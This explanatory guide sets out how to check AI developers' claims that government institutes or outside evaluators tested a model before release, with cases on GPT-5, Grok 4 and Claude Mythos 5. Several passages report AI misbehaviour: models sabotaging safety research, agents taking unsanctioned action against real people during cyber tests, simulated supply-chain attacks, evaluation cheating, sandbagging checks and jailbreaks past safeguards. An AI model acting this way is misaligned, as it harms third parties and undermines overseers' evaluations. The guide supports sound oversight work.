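# Verifying developers' claims that government institutes or third parties tested an AI model

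## Who tests AI models before release, and where developers report it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and most of the large ones also let outsiders do some of the testing. These external evaluators include government institutes, non-profits, specialist companies and academic groups. The public usually learns of their work from the developer's system card, a document published with a new model that describes its abilities, its safeguards and the tests it went through. Google calls its version a model card. Developers often state in the card, in a sentence or two, that a named institute or company tested the model before release. Checking such a statement involves working out what the developer is claiming, then looking for supporting evidence that the developer doesn't control.

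OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors help to validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust in its evaluations. It regularly includes summaries of the assessors' pre-deployment work in its system cards, and some assessors have published longer reports. Developers presumably also have a commercial reason to report outside testing, since a company selling to governments and large businesses benefits if it can name a government institute that has examined its product.

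Readers tend to give more weight to a system card's statement that an outside body tested the model than to the developer's own results. The developer has a financial stake in the release, and the outside body is supposed to have none. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI below) argues that third-party evaluations like its own draw legitimacy from independence and the absence of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to examine. But the developer also wrote the statement about outside testing, so unless someone else confirms it, it is not independent evidence.

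Even when a developer's claim of outside testing is true, it doesn't mean the model passed. The same staff wrote that the science was too young for outside evaluations to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe.

### What outside testing is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts third-party assessment by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

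In confirmation, an outside assessor checks the developer's own work. The most direct way is to rerun some of the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. The assessor can also review the design of the tests without running any, for example by considering whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or the assessor can look for weak steps in the whole argument, from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release.

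Robustness means that outsiders use their own methods to check whether the safety conclusions still hold. This includes adversarial testing, where the evaluator tries to bypass the model's safeguards with techniques a malicious user might use.

Supplementation gives a developer outside expertise or extra staff. For example, a developer without enough virologists might bring some in to design a specialised assessment. The Forum acknowledges that this work is "less about evaluating claims related to the safety of a model" than about adding to the developer's own capabilities.

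A phrase like "external testing" can cover confirmation, robustness work and supplementation, though supplementation provides much less of a check on the developer than the other two. OpenAI's own examples vary widely. For GPT-5, outside groups ran their own evaluations of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested how dangerous a bad actor could make the model by training it further. It ran those experiments itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the big developers have the infrastructure to repeat them. The assessors' recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited subject-matter experts to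 try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that would answer any request, then score how much it would help a novice and someone like themselves.

The Forum also acknowledges that few organisations can do these assessments rigorously and securely, and that there are no technical standards for them, so two evaluators' results on the same model may be hard to compare.

### The government institutes

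UK AISI has been building its evaluation team since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not a separate regulator.

In its first year it prioritised four areas. For misuse, it examined whether a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack. For societal impacts, it examined questions such as how far a model can manipulate people's beliefs. It also tested whether models could autonomously carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight, and how strong their safeguards were.

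UK AISI's testing methods vary a good deal in effort. Automated question sets take the least effort, with a second AI model grading the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model trying to get harmful help from it. Uplift studies take the most effort, and measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. A light automated round could take a few days and the heaviest work several weeks, but any of these would appear in a system card as testing by UK AISI.

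The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, so system cards from 2024 refer to "US AISI" and "UK AISI", both since renamed. At the end of September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order to rebrand AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). It is unclear whether the order will change CAISI's name.

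CAISI focuses on national security. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement does not name the models, so outsiders cannot match the total against the claims in system cards. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can measure the underlying model's capabilities. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

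Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to those in Britain and the United States, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### Evaluators outside government

Four names recur, and each has a speciality.

- METR, a non-profit in California, tests how well models work on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes about half the time.
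- Apollo Research, which grew up in the cluster of organisations around the British institute, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues aims of its own while hiding them from its developers or overseers. It published a report on OpenAI's o1.
- SecureBio tests biological risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test measures how far a model can help with practical problems in virology.
- Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests offensive cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It has published an assessment of GPT-5.

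These groups work under contract with the developer, so their position differs from a government institute's. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they write before they publish it. These arrangements don't show that the tests are biased, but "independent" here refers to the assessors' method and judgement, since the company being tested provides their access and often their money.

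### Access by agreement

Evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and governments have mostly relied on voluntary agreements for this. In an early agreement, made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to an arrangement for governments to test next-generation models before and after deployment. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists all nine companies, which do not include xAI.

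In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a more specific agreement, a memorandum of understanding giving the US institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release" (Silicon UK, *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*). CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that the two partnerships were "ongoing" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that same month, bringing the number of companies known to have agreements with CAISI to five.

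It is unconfirmed whether Meta has a testing agreement with CAISI. In June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for review, and Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, according to a New York Times report relayed in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. That September, Meta signed the voluntary accord that the White House drew up with AI companies, but this doesn't show that it has a testing agreement with CAISI, because Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as a set of promises about internal controls, independent audits and board oversight.

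The evidence on the British side is patchier. Microsoft announced agreements with both institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The British agreement covers research on high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Google DeepMind has a research memorandum with UK AISI, which the institute presents as building on their existing work together on model testing. It is part of a wider partnership with the British government. The memorandum behind that partnership is voluntary and not legally binding, according to the notes to the press release from DSIT (2025), the institute's parent department. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the clearest recent evidence is a Telegraph report from October, relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, that UK AISI had regained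 access to unreleased models from those two companies and from Google DeepMind. The report does not mention Meta or xAI.

In September 2026 the White House intervened to stop American developers from sharing new models with UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call this a request, while Butcher calls it an order. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in response. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. It could do little in the meantime because it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and would need new legislation to get that power.

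The American arrangements are also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may offer certain advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not read what it required at that point.

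An agreement between a developer and an institute is only weak evidence for a system card's claim of testing. It makes the claim plausible because it gave the institute a way to access the model. But it doesn't show that the institute used that access for the model in question, and several of these agreements cover joint research as well as testing.

### The promise to disclose

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society groups and the public take part in assessing the risks of its models, and in judging whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it follows that framework.

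Because of the words "if at all", the clause does not oblige a company to have outsiders test its models, and a company that used none could comply by saying so. On a natural reading, though, the company must tell the public either way. It can explain how governments are involved without naming the institute or giving the date of the test, the version of the model or the result. The commitments figured in the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some jurisdictions have since added legal duties of disclosure.

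## What a claim of external testing asserts, and what would confirm it

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its product executive Dianne Penn said the model had first gone through internal evaluations, internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Her statement means that someone outside Anthropic tried to make the model misbehave before launch. It doesn't identify the tester or the findings, so anyone who wanted to check it wouldn't know whom to ask.

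Most claims in system cards are more detailed than this, though they usually leave something out too. It helps to check each part of a claim separately, because evidence that confirms the date of a test may not show which version was tested or what the result was.

### The parts of a claim

The sentence "X tested our model before release" raises eight questions. Readers can answer some of them from the sentence itself, and they tend to assume answers to the rest.

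- Who tested the model? The claim needs a name, and the name should belong to a real outsider. In its summary of outside testing of GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, includes Microsoft's AI Red Team. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.
- Which version did they test? Developers save checkpoints during training, and testers often get one of these instead of the model that users later meet. Safeguards can differ as well. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, as Anthropic explains in their joint system card, and only Fable 5 has the extra safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity work. A test of Mythos 5 therefore can't show whether those safeguards hold.
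- When did they test it? OpenAI's outside red-teamers used versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. The model launched on 13 May, so some of their work came after release.
- For how long? A tester who gets access seven days before launch may spend only two or three of them testing.
- With what access? The tester may have had black-box access only, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. Or it may also have seen the model's written reasoning, or used a helpful-only version, which has no training to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to the black-box kind and dependent on the developer's discretion.
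- For which risks? An evaluator that measured a model's hacking ability hasn't shown whether the model helps people make pathogens.
- With what result? There may not be one. Apollo Research had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and declined to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.
- With what effect on the release? The security group FAR.AI found partial weaknesses in GPT-5's biological safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was working on some of them and would strengthen the system after deployment, so it released the model with some weaknesses still open.

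The tester's name matters most in practice, because an outsider who has it knows whose website to search and whom to ask about the other seven points.

### Four verdicts

Each part of a claim gets its own verdict, and a single sentence can earn several.

A part of a claim is "confirmed" when a statement that the developer neither wrote nor controlled supports it, and "asserted only" when its only support is the developer's word. Many accurate claims will permanently remain "asserted only" because testers often have no duty to publish anything, so the label is not an accusation.

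Part of a claim is contradicted when independent evidence is incompatible with it, but it's worth first checking whether both statements could be true. For example, OpenAI's system card for o3 gives the length of METR's work on the model as 15 days, while METR's own report gives it as three weeks. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both may describe the same period.

The remaining verdict, true but misleading, is possible because people don't take sentences only at their literal meaning. They assume that speakers will mention anything relevant they know, and they draw conclusions from what is left out. If a lawyer tells a client "I've read some of the contract", the client concludes that the lawyer hasn't read all of it, although the sentence would still be true if the lawyer had. Philosophers of language call this kind of conclusion an implicature.

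When a developer says that a government institute tested a model before release, most people will suppose that the institute had roughly the model they are now using, had enough time, looked at the dangers they worry about and found nothing alarming. They may also suppose that the developer waited for the results before deciding to release. The developer has claimed none of this. The statement would be true even if the institute had an early checkpoint for three days and examined only hacking, but it would leave readers with a false belief.

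To reach this verdict, a checker has to identify the false belief and have evidence that it is false. Vague wording isn't enough, because the missing details may turn out to be what the reader supposed. The checker also has to consider the surrounding text, since a developer that prints the limits of a test next to the claim has given readers what they need to avoid the mistake.

### Kinds of evidence

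The kinds of evidence below are ordered by how much the developer controls them, from least to most. The exception is anonymous press reports, which come last because readers can't tell who controls them.

The tester's own report is the best evidence. US AISI (2024), as the American institute was then called, published a technical report on a "pre-deployment evaluation" of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covers the model's cyber and software abilities and the strength of its safeguards, so it confirms who tested which model, when and for which risks. It is dated 19 November 2024, and the model came out on 22 October, so for four weeks the public had no such report to check the claim against. A tester's report can also identify the exact version tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues list "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" among the four models they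 tested and explain that it was a pre-release snapshot. This confirms that UK AISI had the model early, but it also means that the released version may differ. A tester's report usually can't show whether the developer changed anything in response, and the developer may have reviewed the report before publication.

An on-the-record answer from an official or executive is quicker to get than a report, and it can address the exact point that a card leaves out, if the question is narrow and the person chooses to answer it. In September 2026 the Financial Times asked about a report that UK AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which leaves open whether the institute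 had the model.

Freedom-of-information laws in Britain and the United States let outsiders request documents that a government institute never planned to publish, such as an email showing what day access began. These documents are valuable because officials wrote them at the time for their own use. But officials can withhold material for reasons including commercial confidentiality and national security, so a refusal reveals very little about whether a test took place. The laws also don't cover private testers such as METR or Apollo Research.

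The next source of evidence is the tester's text inside the system card, which often has the most detailed figures available. The GPT-5 card, for example, reports that in Irregular's tests the model solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Readers can reasonably expect a tester to object if a developer publishes false numbers under its name. But they can't see what the developer cut, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its cards.

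A developer's paraphrase carries less information. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarises METR's external testing in one sentence, writing that it "produced findings consistent with this assessment". A reader can learn from this that METR did some testing and that Anthropic sees no conflict with its own view. "Consistent with" could describe findings that strongly support Anthropic's assessment, or findings from a test too limited to contradict it.

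Developers also describe outside testing in a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute sends them for its safety index. Companies write their own answers, so the replies can't confirm anything, but in response to the fixed questions they give details that cards omit, such as whether outsiders finished testing before the company's own staff began using the model widely. Even a "yes" may not mean that a test was completed. In the published replies for the mid-2025 edition, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose "Yes – external testing was commissioned" and then explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name.

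Press reports from unnamed sources can reveal facts that nobody will state publicly. The report about Mythos 5.1 was of this kind, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described the reported exclusion as the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. Readers can't judge what an unnamed source could have known, or tell whether the source works for the developer, the institute or a rival. Such a report is a good reason to ask the developer and the institute directly, but until one of them answers, it is weak evidence for calling a claim confirmed or contradicted.

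### Steps of a check

1. Copy the claim word for word, note the date and save the document. Developers revise system cards after publication, and Anthropic has corrected the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
2. Go through the eight parts and mark which ones the developer states. For each missing part, write down what an ordinary reader would assume.
3. Find the release date. If the developer released the model in stages, note each stage, because people disagree about which one counts.
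4. Search the tester's own publications. METR's *Evaluation reports* is a dated list that marks each report "Partnership" or "No company involvement", which helps to separate tests done with the developer from tests of models that were already public.
5. Compare the two accounts for the model's name, the dates, the risks and the figures. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents an interface for doing this with benchmark scores. It separates a developer's results from third parties' and displays how far the scores for the same test diverge.
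6. Ask the tester, then the developer. "Did your staff have access to this model before 7 August?" is harder to sidestep than a question about how the two organisations work together. If the tester is a public body, file a freedom-of-information request as well.
7. Give each part its verdict and date the result, since a tester may publish later. A part for which the search found nothing remains asserted only.

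### A confirmed claim: METR and GPT-5

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that METR had evaluated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the model, over three weeks for risks from autonomy. The card gives no dates for the evaluation.

METR confirms that it tested GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) refers to its "pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5", and its list of reports has an entry for GPT-5, marked as a partnership and dated 7 August 2025, the day of release. According to METR's published timeline, which miclchen reproduces, METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch.

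The dates also support the claimed duration. Preliminary results came 22 days after first access, which fits the three weeks that both organisations give. In its survey reply, however, OpenAI gave the longest continuous access for any outside tester as more than two weeks, although it could have chosen "more than three weeks". Perhaps METR's access had gaps, or OpenAI counted only the period of active work. If anything, the reply understates the period.

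It is less clear which version METR tested. OpenAI said in the survey that outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also answered yes to a separate question about whether it had released the version that went through its final safety evaluations, and added that all its internal evaluations had used the final checkpoint. METR's evaluation wasn't internal, so that answer doesn't cover it. Based on these statements, the claim that METR's published figures describe the released model is asserted but unconfirmed.

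Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual and that this had allowed a more meaningful evaluation. METR could read the model's reasoning in some assessments. It used an automated monitor to search 789 runs for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and found no clear evidence of it.

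METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". OpenAI stated, for instance, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model and had not directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR reported that the answers increased its confidence in its results. The public has no way to check these answers, so even a confirmed outside test can rest partly on the developer's word.

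METR examined whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, deceive researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or copy itself and operate beyond human control. It tentatively judged all of these unlikely. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR published its own full report, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's summary of these results. METR did not test for risks from biological weapons or hacking, which other evaluators covered.

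A short version of the claim could mislead people about how the testing affected the release. METR noted that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed when it got access, because these risks also arise from a company's internal use of a model and from theft of its weights. Consistent with this, OpenAI said in its survey reply that the external tests were completed after broad internal deployment. Someone who hears that METR tested GPT-5 before release may well wrongly assume that the check came before the model could do any harm. OpenAI included METR's caveat in the card, so the card is not misleading on this point, but a press release that mentioned the testing without the caveat would be.

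### A claim with no name attached: Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and drew criticism at once. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that it had done so "without any documentation of their safety testing", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, disputed the criticism on X, according to Futurism. Marks works for a competitor and Hendrycks advises the company, so neither is a neutral witness.

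xAI made its claim of outside testing later that year, in a survey reply printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The question was whether the company had commissioned organisations with no financial or governance ties to it to test the model for dangerous capabilities before public release. The form asked companies that answered yes to list the testers and the risks they covered. xAI chose yes and listed nothing.

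xAI did answer the follow-up questions. It said that outside testers had a helpful-only version of the model and that at least one had continuous access for more than five weeks, which is longer than any other company reported. It also said that the external tests were complete before broad internal deployment and that testers could publish after a company review. As described, these terms are better than the ones OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

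The length of access and the order of events are specific enough to check, and a tester could confirm or deny them in a sentence, but an outsider can't follow up without knowing who the tester was. The risks are missing too, because they belonged in the same part of the form as the testers' names, and the survey had no questions about results or any effect on the release. xAI also replied that it had released the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but that question didn't cover whether the outside testers had used that version.

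Several outside organisations tested Grok 4, but none is confirmed to be xAI's unnamed tester. METR's progress report lists Grok 4 among "other models evaluated" without giving a date, and METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for a Grok model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have provided METR with access and tokens, but METR also evaluates some models after release without the developer's involvement. METR could be the unnamed tester, but these publications do not establish that it was.

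Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, confirmed on the record that the foundation had also tested Grok 4. He told Scientific American that xAI had contacted the foundation with its results, and that the foundation had then tested the model independently on data xAI had never seen. But the foundation's puzzles measure abstract reasoning, and the survey question was about dangerous capabilities. If xAI cited this work as external safety testing, the statement that an independent non-profit had tested Grok 4 would be true but misleading. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking platform, ranked Grok 4 highest on its Intelligence Index at the time, but that index doesn't measure dangerous capabilities either.

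xAI answered "No" to the same question in the mid-2025 edition of the survey, which is slight evidence in its favour because it shows that the company doesn't answer "Yes" automatically. Later documents don't add support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the system card for Grok 4.1 doesn't specify any external testing, and xAI is not among the companies that returned the 2026 survey. Every part of the Grok 4 claim that xAI filled in is supported only by xAI's own statement, though nothing public contradicts it.

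### Checking a whole system card: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In 2026, researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, asked how far outsiders could verify the entire system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents but didn't test the models, so their findings concern what a reader can verify, not whether Anthropic's numbers are right.

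Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods. Others need very large computing budgets, or model configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public interface. When Simula published the analysis, outsiders couldn't use either model, because Anthropic had shut both down to comply with a US export control directive.

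The researchers found similar practices across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which is when a model has seen test material during training, making its scores too high. But Anthropic no longer disclosed some of the details about contamination that it once had. The researchers concluded that the card overstated how much of it readers could verify.

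The researchers' sharpest criticism concerns an outside test by UK AISI, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Anthropic included the finding in the card, but under a reassuring headline, and the researchers called this the clearest sign that the model was presented more favourably than the evidence warranted. They noted comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

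A reader who saw only the headline could know that UK AISI had tested the model but misunderstand what it found. The sevenfold increase could be a rise from 1% to 7% or from 0.01% to 0.07%, so a reader needs the underlying rates and the number of trials, preferably from UK AISI itself, to judge how serious the change is.

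## What it shows when the testing body says nothing

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that a government institute tested its model, but an outsider searches the institute's website and finds nothing about the test. The more often the institute publishes after a test, the more this absence should count against the claim. If it rarely publishes, most true claims will also have no report on its website.

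The institutes' habits have changed more than once since 2024, so a publication rate from one year can mislead in the next.

### The joint reports of 2024

The British and American institutes jointly produced the November 2024 report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. They compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models. The model solved 32.5% of the American team's 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British team used 47 challenges, most of them private, and the model solved 36% of those at the "apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. The American team got past the safeguards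 in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), and the British team did so routinely.

For someone checking a claim, the details about procedure are more useful than the scores. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model went public, and called them preliminary because their time and resources were limited. The report's biology results come only from the American institute, because UK AISI was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". So an institute can confirm that it ran a test and still withhold the results that many people would most want to see.

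A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December 2024, according to UK AISI's list of blog posts.

The institutes published two reports in two months, but they did not routinely publish their tests. UK AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, and in October its staff wrote that it had "conducted several pre-deployment tests". Yet the Sonnet report, a month later, is the earliest post on the list whose title or summary names a model tested before release. The public had no obvious way to match the earlier tests to particular models.

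After the o1 report, eleven months passed before another title or summary on the list named a commercial model. Government testing continued in the meantime. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, including configurations that the public never saw, as Ticong recounts. In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents two years of test results as trends. A report of that kind gives little help in checking a claim about one model.

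### Claims and publications since November 2025

UK AISI resumed publishing about individual models in November 2025. The table below compares its posts up to 26 October 2026 with the developers' cards. The information about the cards comes from the external-testing section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Simula's review of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the summary in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. "Not checked" means that the comparison does not cover the card's wording.

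| Release | Developer's card on government testing | UK AISI's own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Not checked | Alignment tests of a pre-release snapshot, 26 November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Has a section on external testing; wording not checked | Cyber evaluation, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Not checked | Cyber evaluation, around the start of May 2026 |
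| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Includes a UK AISI finding on Mythos 5, according to Simula | Report on an incident during a July cyber test; follow-up on 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Not checked | The same incident report |
| Kimi K3, mid-2026 | Not checked | Joint cyber assessment with CAISI, July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | External-testing section thanks testers but names no institute; later sections not checked | No post named for either |
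| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Summary mentions external jailbreak testing; rest not checked | Post on simulated supply-chain attacks, 28 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September 2026 | Not checked | No post named for any of them |
| Google's Gemini models, whole period | Not checked | No post named for any of them |

The titles of UK AISI's posts don't always name the models tested. A post of 27 April 2026 on whether models would sabotage safety research refers only to "recent frontier models", and a post of 21 July reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber evaluations. A model with no post of its own may still appear in one of these, so a checker should search the text as well as the titles.

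The table shows that UK AISI now publishes something about nearly every leading Anthropic or OpenAI model it is known to have tested. But outsiders mostly know about a test because the institute published something, so the count leaves out any tests it kept quiet about.

A fairer estimate would start from the few tests that became public in some other way. In September, for example, the Cabinet Office told Kelly that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. UK AISI published a post about the model roughly three weeks later. The post is about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, so it isn't a full account of the pre-release testing.

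Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 includes a UK AISI finding about the model, but UK AISI itself wrote about the model only later, after an incident during testing. In a cyber evaluation on 28 July, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. UK AISI described the evaluation as routine and disclosed it because of what the agents did, so the public might never have heard of it if the agents had stayed within bounds.

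UK AISI has an agreement with Google DeepMind, but no title or summary on the list names a Gemini model. The institute either tests fewer of Google's models than of Anthropic's and OpenAI's or writes about them less, and the list doesn't show which. Either way, a publication rate estimated from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can't be assumed to apply to Gemini.

In the US, CAISI's published count of evaluations doesn't identify the models. The British list includes one CAISI model assessment in this period, of Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot. The absence of a public CAISI report on an unreleased American model is probably normal.

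### The arguments over confidentiality

UK AISI tests models by invitation, which is probably its strongest reason for discretion about what it finds. If it published everything, companies that disliked reading about their models' faults could decline the next test, and it might soon have no models to test.

Recent events give some reason to doubt that publication drives developers away. In August UK AISI disclosed the incident with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both posts were unflattering, yet in October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access to both companies' models. This is weak evidence because it covers only two companies over a few months, and developers that have cooperated less in the past may react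 differently.

Testing can also be useful without publicity. UK AISI uses its findings in its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to a UK government factsheet. A developer that learns privately about a weakness can fix it before anyone exploits it.

Evaluators may also keep information confidential because of what the tests contain. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's department for innovation and industry, lists three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding. Some test sets contain dangerous information, such as questions and correct answers about making weapons. A full account of how testers broke through a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. If test questions become public, developers may end up training later models on them, and a high score would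 then show little about ability. ISED proposes giving the public enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as other governments more detail, and the developer what it needs to fix the model.

These are good reasons to leave things out of a report, but they don't justify having no report. A sentence such as "we tested this version of the model for cyber risks between these two dates" wouldn't help an attacker or spoil a test. ISED's default is to "maximize transparency", and it asks evaluators to give at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest.

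Keeping the bare fact of a test secret therefore needs a different justification. Before launch, announcing a test would reveal an unreleased product, but that reason no longer applies after launch. An institute might also worry that people would treat "tested by the government" as a seal of approval, which UK AISI's staff have said their evaluations can't provide. This worry has some merit, but developers already use the phrase in their system cards, and if the institute says nothing, they choose the wording.

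If the institute says nothing, the developer's claim may be the only public account of work that taxpayers paid for. Readers can't tell from the silence whether the claim is true, exaggerated or invented. ISED argues that without clear reporting, nobody can trust results, compare them or use them to make decisions.

Outsiders also can't tell who decided that an institute should stay quiet. They can't distinguish scientists withholding a finding because it would help people build weapons, which is a reason to trust them, from political officials withholding it because it is awkward, which is a reason for suspicion. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a White House office had recently asked officials at the American centre to report to it informally. The centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence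 (CAISSI), is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the report described concerns about its independence.

### How much silence should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out what a missing report is worth. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks for a report, that the test took place. Let c be the probability that the institute publishes something if it did run the test. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the test took place is:

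p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

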